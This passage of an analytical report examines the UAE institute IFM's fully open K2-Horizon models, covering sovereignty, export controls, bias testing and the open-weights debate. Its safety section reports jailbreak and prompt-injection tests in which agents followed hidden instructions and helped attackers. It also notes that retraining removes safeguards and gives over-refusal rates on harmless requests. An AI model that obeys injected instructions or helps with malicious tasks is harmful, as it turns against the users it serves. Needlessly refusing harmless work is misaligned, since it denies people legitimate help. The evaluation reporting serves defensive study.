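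Then Chinese models began to look like a less secure option too. From July, officials in Beijing held talks on curbing foreign access to them, and in October China drafted export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, examined the consequences in "A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty". The controls are only a draft, and even if adopted they would not affect models already downloaded. But Beijing could stop companies from publishing new weights, or have them publish weaker models and keep the best ones in China.

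### What a third-country model protects against

The American and Chinese cases are different dangers, and a fully open model from Abu Dhabi helps with them to different degrees.

K2-Horizon completely protects its users against a shutdown like the one on 12 June, but so does every other downloaded open-weight model, including GLM-5.2. A ministry worried only about a shutdown doesn't need a model from outside the United States and China.

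K2-Horizon has more to offer if Chinese releases end. Old weights would keep working, but they would fall behind, and their users couldn't build a successor from the weights alone. IFM's code, logs and pre-training data would give another country a large head start. The flagship's pre-training may have cost as little as $4.4 million in computing, which most governments could afford. They would still need the chips and a team that can handle a training run that fails dozens of times.

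A country that adopts K2-Horizon and waits for the next version still depends on Abu Dhabi, which could also change its policy. IFM itself has relied on American chips and on new Chinese models as teachers, so restrictions in either country could slow its next model. K2-Horizon also cannot replace the strongest American models. An organisation that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have kept a service running on an open model, but probably with worse results on difficult work.

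A government can also take a cheaper route, as Rio did, by downloading an existing model, training it further on local material and running it on its own machines. Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen. A country that pre-trains from scratch knows what went into its model and, more importantly, gains practice in making one. Those benefits may not justify the cost for a country that mostly wants a dependable assistant in its own language. Pre-training makes more sense as insurance against a time when there is no good new model to adapt. One or two countries could provide much of that insurance for everyone if they published their work as IFM does.

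### Why the UAE gives its models away

Influence abroad is one clear motive. In an interview in *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025), Xing described the UAE as a "strong island" of alignment with the United States in the Middle East. He called MBZUAI an "ambassador center" for American research norms such as openness and intellectual freedom, and warned that if Washington neglected institutions like it, other countries would set the direction. Goldman thinks the UAE wants "a seat at the table" rather than to win the AI race, and that it hopes to be the partner American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle turn to first.

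In July 2025 Xing presented the university as an extension of American influence. That fits awkwardly with the language of sovereignty, and six months later the university was celebrating independence. Both descriptions may be true. A small country that buys its chips from the United States has good reason to stay close to it, and a model of its own gives it something to bargain with.

The other motive is economic. The UAE has spent decades trying to depend less on oil, and the government sees AI as one of the industries that could replace oil. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *MBZUAI Unveils K2 Think V2* describes the model as part of a strategy to make the country a producer of foundational AI as well as a consumer. Free models bring in no licence fees, so any income has to come from elsewhere, such as G42 selling access to them through Compass, or companies and researchers moving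 to Abu Dhabi.

Those who call a model a national asset but let anyone copy it, including rivals, usually argue that sovereignty lies in being able to build a model, and that publishing the result doesn't take this ability away. After the K2-Horizon release, IFM still had its engineers, its servers and what it had learned from 40 rollbacks. If the goal is influence, IFM almost has to give the model away, because a model that only Emiratis can use doesn't build goodwill abroad. Xing also told Goldman that open source "applies pressure on closed systems", which helps a country that would otherwise be a customer of those systems.

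The reply works well while IFM's models are behind the leaders, since a rival gains little from copying them. It would be harder to defend if IFM had a model that gave its owner a real advantage. IFM also only partly meets the standard the reply sets. If sovereignty is the ability to build, the UAE has shown that it can organise and pay for a large training run, but not that it could do so without American chips.

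### Does the model carry its sponsor's views?

A government that pays for a model might want it to speak well of the government. IFM tested K2-Horizon on up to 200 questions from each of four sets about the UAE, and gave the same questions to K2-V2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Test | K2-Horizon | K2-V2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
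| Neutrality on controversial questions | 0.818 | 0.856 | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Accuracy on public figures | 0.922 | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.910 |
| Accuracy on UAE leadership | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.779 | 0.650 |

The neutrality test uses deliberately leading questions about UAE institutions and people. IFM considers a balanced answer, not a refusal, the ideal response. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded each response on four aspects of neutrality. K2-Horizon refused 12% of the questions and gave fully neutral answers to 71%.

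Refusals inflate the scores because they automatically pass the checks for balance. K2-V2 came out ahead because it refused 29.5% of the questions. Assuming every refusal earned full marks, K2-Horizon scored about 0.79 on the questions it answered and K2-V2 about 0.80, which is almost the same. K2-Horizon would still lead Kimi K3 after the same correction.

But a neutral answer can be inaccurate. If a leading question concerns a well-documented abuse, a balanced reply could make the evidence look weaker than it is. IFM chose the questions and decided what counts as balance, and a model trained to be gentle with its sponsor could do well on this test. The refusal test has a similar problem. It covers requests about government bodies and members of the royal families, among others, and the K2 Team suggests that the Chinese models missed some harmful requests because they lacked regional context.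 UAE law punishes online material that damages the state's reputation, so a request that seems harmful in Abu Dhabi could be ordinary political criticism elsewhere.

The leadership test uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge. IFM drew them from a private knowledge base that was unlikely to be in any model's training data, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't check the answer key. Kimi K3's lead of 11 points is probably too large to be chance with about 200 questions, while K2-Horizon's lead of 1.5 points over DeepSeek-V4-Flash could easily be chance. The result is mild evidence that IFM didn't drill its model on facts about the country's leaders. The test doesn't measure the model's attitude towards them, since a model can answer detailed questions about a minister's career correctly and still flatter or criticise the minister.

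A better test would be to ask K2-Horizon the same leading questions about several governments, changing only the names and the relevant facts. It would be hard to accuse the model of favouritism if its answers were equally balanced about the UAE, Qatar, Iran and the United States, but if they were balanced about the UAE and blunt about the others, the high neutrality score would itself be a sign of bias. Anyone can run this test because the weights are public.

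## How the case for openness meets the risks of open weights

Public weights let outsiders check K2-Horizon for bias, but they also let people use it in ways that IFM would never support. The main objection to publishing a capable model is that its developer can do very little about problems discovered afterwards.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that keeps its model private runs it on its own servers, where it can look for signs of misuse, ban customers, fix its safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can keep and share their copies, and nobody can monitor what they do on private machines.

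Before publishing the model, the developer can still train it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can retrain it, and this often removes the refusals easily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own purposes.

The objection also depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, since none of this matters much if the model can't do anything dangerous. AISI measured the lag for cyberattacks in July 2026, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag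 had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

Defenders therefore have perhaps half a year to work with the strongest closed systems before attackers can get something similar without safeguards. This lead may not hold for the next generation, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar advances.

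### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument over open weights became much more heated after 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's strength rattled Silicon Valley and prompted American companies to defend open weights publicly.

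Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to aim protections at demonstrated harms. Microsoft later closed the list at more than 270 signatories.

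MBZUAI, IFM and LLM360 did not sign the letter. That probably doesn't mean much, since most of the signatories are companies and the Allen Institute for AI didn't sign either. Nvidia, Amazon, Nebius and Hugging Face, which all supply or host IFM's work, did sign. IFM's conduct is also consistent with the letter, since it released six models less than six weeks later. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, as IFM does.

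Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban. Anthropic instead wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and stop industrial-scale distillation. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services.

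The main disagreement between the letter and Amodei is whether defenders gain as much from a capable model as attackers do. The letter cites cybersecurity, where a company can use AI to find a flaw and then send a fix to millions of computers. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he worries that a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver. Both could be right about their own examples, so good results on cybersecurity wouldn't show that a model is safe to publish.

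A day after Amodei's reply, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, although OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights.

The US government has so far left American open-weight models alone. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that a White House framework of 4 August asks developers to voluntarily submit models for testing before release, but only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November officials were considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. K2-Horizon is neither American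 nor Chinese, so neither measure clearly applies to it. Officials would have to decide whether a model that learned partly from Kimi K3 counts as Chinese.

### Tiered release and IFM's missing threshold

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose options between fully open and fully closed models. They would let most developers keep publishing weights. If a model exceeded agreed safety thresholds but was still valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox without getting the weights. A developer that couldn't release a model safely in any form would have to keep it private.

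Limiting access to vetted researchers would preserve much of the scientific value of IFM's work, since a biologist can study a dangerous ability without everyone else having the model. But it fits badly with sovereignty, because someone has to decide who counts as vetted, and a country that must apply for access is again asking for permission. Özcan and colleagues accept that their plan could leave most of the world without the most capable models. The plan also needs thresholds that nobody has agreed on.

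IFM could set its own policy on misuse, but it doesn't appear to have published one or said which test results would stop a release. When MBZUAI (2025) launched the institute, it said that international advisory boards and peer review balanced its openness. Those can protect the quality of research, but they don't determine when a model is too dangerous to publish. In January, IFM's K2 Think V2 post reported safety rates of 97% to 98% in three areas and 83% in a fourth, which covered privacy and physical safety. IFM labelled the risk in that fourth area "Critical" and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable for a model of modest ability, but IFM didn't explain the decision.

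### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Below that threshold, developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from others. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

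All six K2-Horizon models appear to fall below the threshold. The 32B model comes closest. Its pre-training took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and mid-training added roughly a tenth. The Act also counts the computing used to make synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and GPT-OSS-120B has about 5 billion active parameters, so its 6.4 trillion tokens would have taken around 6.5 × 10²² operations. Qwen3-32B's tokens would have taken a similar amount. The total for the 32B model is about half the threshold.

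The flagship, although the stronger model, reaches about a quarter of it. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to which K2-Horizon model could do the most harm. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but unless it does, IFM can use the exemption. Publishing the pre-training data should also make the required summary easy to write.

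### What IFM's safety tests found

IFM tested K2-Horizon's safety, and *K2-Horizon* reports the weaknesses in detail. The chat evaluation used up to 200 prompts from each of 88 English prompt sets, and GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. The flagship scored 0.976 for refusing plainly harmful requests, and even the smallest model scored 0.873.

The flagship was much worse at recognising harmless requests that sound dangerous, wrongly declining about half of them on two difficult tests. It was still more helpful than K2-V2 across all the tests of unnecessary refusal, scoring 0.800 to K2-V2's 0.637. But it gave way more often to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, scoring 0.918 to K2-V2's 0.967. The two models tied overall at 0.901, although the flagship was less cautious and more useful.

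In the second evaluation, K2-Horizon worked as an agent on 311 tasks in sandboxes, using tools such as a browser and a file system. Of these tasks, 254 were malicious. In 194 of them the user asked directly for something harmful, and in another 20 the user worked up to it over several turns. The remaining 40 tested prompt injection, in which the user makes an innocent request but the agent reads a web page, file or tool output that contains hidden instructions. GPT-4o scored most of the results from 0 to 3, where a score below 2 meant that the agent gave no usable help towards the harmful goal.

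| Result | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| No usable help, direct requests | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| No usable help, prompt injection | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Full refusal, prompt injection | 2.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

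GLM-5.2's overall lead is too large to be due to chance, while K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by a single task. The widest gap was on malicious tasks involving files, where K2-Horizon refused 30% and GLM-5.2 refused 85%. According to the K2 Team, K2-Horizon recognises dangerous words better than dangerous actions.

K2-Horizon fully refused in 2.5% of the prompt injection tasks, or one task out of 40. That rate may look worse than it is, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions and finished the user's job wouldn't necessarily count as refusing. The more important result is that the agent gave the attacker usable help in 62.5% of these tasks.

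These results concern two dangers. A high refusal score offers little protection against the misuse that critics of open weights worry about, because a criminal can train the refusals away. The other danger is prompt injection, which harms people who use the model as IFM intended. If IFM finds a fix, it can publish a new version, but it can't update the copies people are already running.

IFM promoted K2-Horizon for agentic work when it launched the models in September, and its technical report describes them as "designed for agentic tasks". The report's safety chapter recommends that a person approve consequential actions and that users restrict the agent's access to files and code execution. It concludes that "unattended or broad-authority agentic use is not supported by these results" for any of the six models. IFM published this advice in November, two months after it released the weights,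 so a company that had set up an unattended assistant by then would have had good reason to change it.

Both evaluations probably make the models look safer than they are, because they used fixed prompts and had no attacker who changed the prompts in response to the models' answers. Neither tested whether K2-Horizon could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or whether it deceives its users. IFM has therefore published nothing on the danger that Amodei raised.

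### What data, code and checkpoints add

A fully open release could be more dangerous than open weights alone. Özcan and colleagues write that releasing data and code as well "expands the attack surface" because it makes a model easier to retrain for another purpose. The code and data would also help someone build a new model without safety training. That person would still need millions of dollars of computing, and anyone with such a budget could probably hire people who already know how to train a model. The code and data would help a small state or a well-funded company much more than a lone criminal.

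IFM's releases include checkpoints from before most of the safety tuning. According to the *K2-V2* model card, the base model is "not optimized for safety, moderation, or refusal behavior". K2-Horizon's early checkpoints may be more useful to an attacker than most base models, because IFM added records of agents at work to the mid-training data. But people can already remove refusals from the finished model without much difficulty, so the early checkpoints save an attacker little work.

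The same checkpoints are useful for safety research. All six K2-Horizon models are weak at recognising harmful actions, and size makes little difference, so the K2 Team attributes the weakness to the training recipe. Outsiders could run the agent tests on checkpoints from successive stages to find out when the weakness appears. Finding the cause would be harder without the agent records that the models learned from.

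Full release also helps researchers study how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, much longer than ordinary safeguards usually last.

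Filtering training data has a serious limit, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. In "Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering", Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. They found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as their models grew.

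Only a developer that does its own pre-training can use this approach, so IFM has an option that a country adapting Qwen doesn't. IFM's published corpus would let other researchers measure how much hazardous material was in most of K2-Horizon's pre-training data. They could also filter the corpus and train a model the size of the 0.9B on it, which is feasible for a university group. Making this research possible is probably the best safety argument for releasing the data, but no one has published results from it yet.

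### How much K2-Horizon adds to the danger

Since people can already download other strong models, a fair test of K2-Horizon is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. For cyberattacks, Kimi K3 sets a high baseline. AISI tested it in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

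K2-Horizon seems to have no comparable published test. The flagship's coding and agent scores are in roughly the same class as GLM-5.2's, and IFM used Kimi K3 as a teacher, which suggests that Kimi K3 is the stronger model. Someone who wanted an open-weight model to help with a cyberattack would probably choose Kimi K3, so the flagship adds little to that risk.

The case is less clear for the small models. Someone with only a laptop can't run Kimi K3, so these models should be compared with others of their size. IFM reports that its 3.7B and 7B models lead those by wide margins on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. K2-Horizon's weakness in expert-level science suggests that it adds little risk in biology, but general science questions don't test for dangerous knowledge.

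The marginal-risk test can also mislead when many developers use it in turn. Each can correctly say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the previous release. After ten such releases, the total increase in risk could be large even though no single release added much.

If IFM reached the frontier, the test would no longer justify a release, because there would be no stronger open-weight model to compare it with, only closed models whose owners can monitor use and ban users. Publishing the weights would take away the months defenders now have to prepare, and publishing everything else would help other developers catch up. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still limit the harm after publication, but only if they apply export controls at the right points.

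IFM could also lose this defence without making much progress itself. If China stopped its laboratories from publishing new weights, a later K2 model could be more capable than any open-weight model already released. IFM would then have to decide whether to publish it without a stronger open model to point to.
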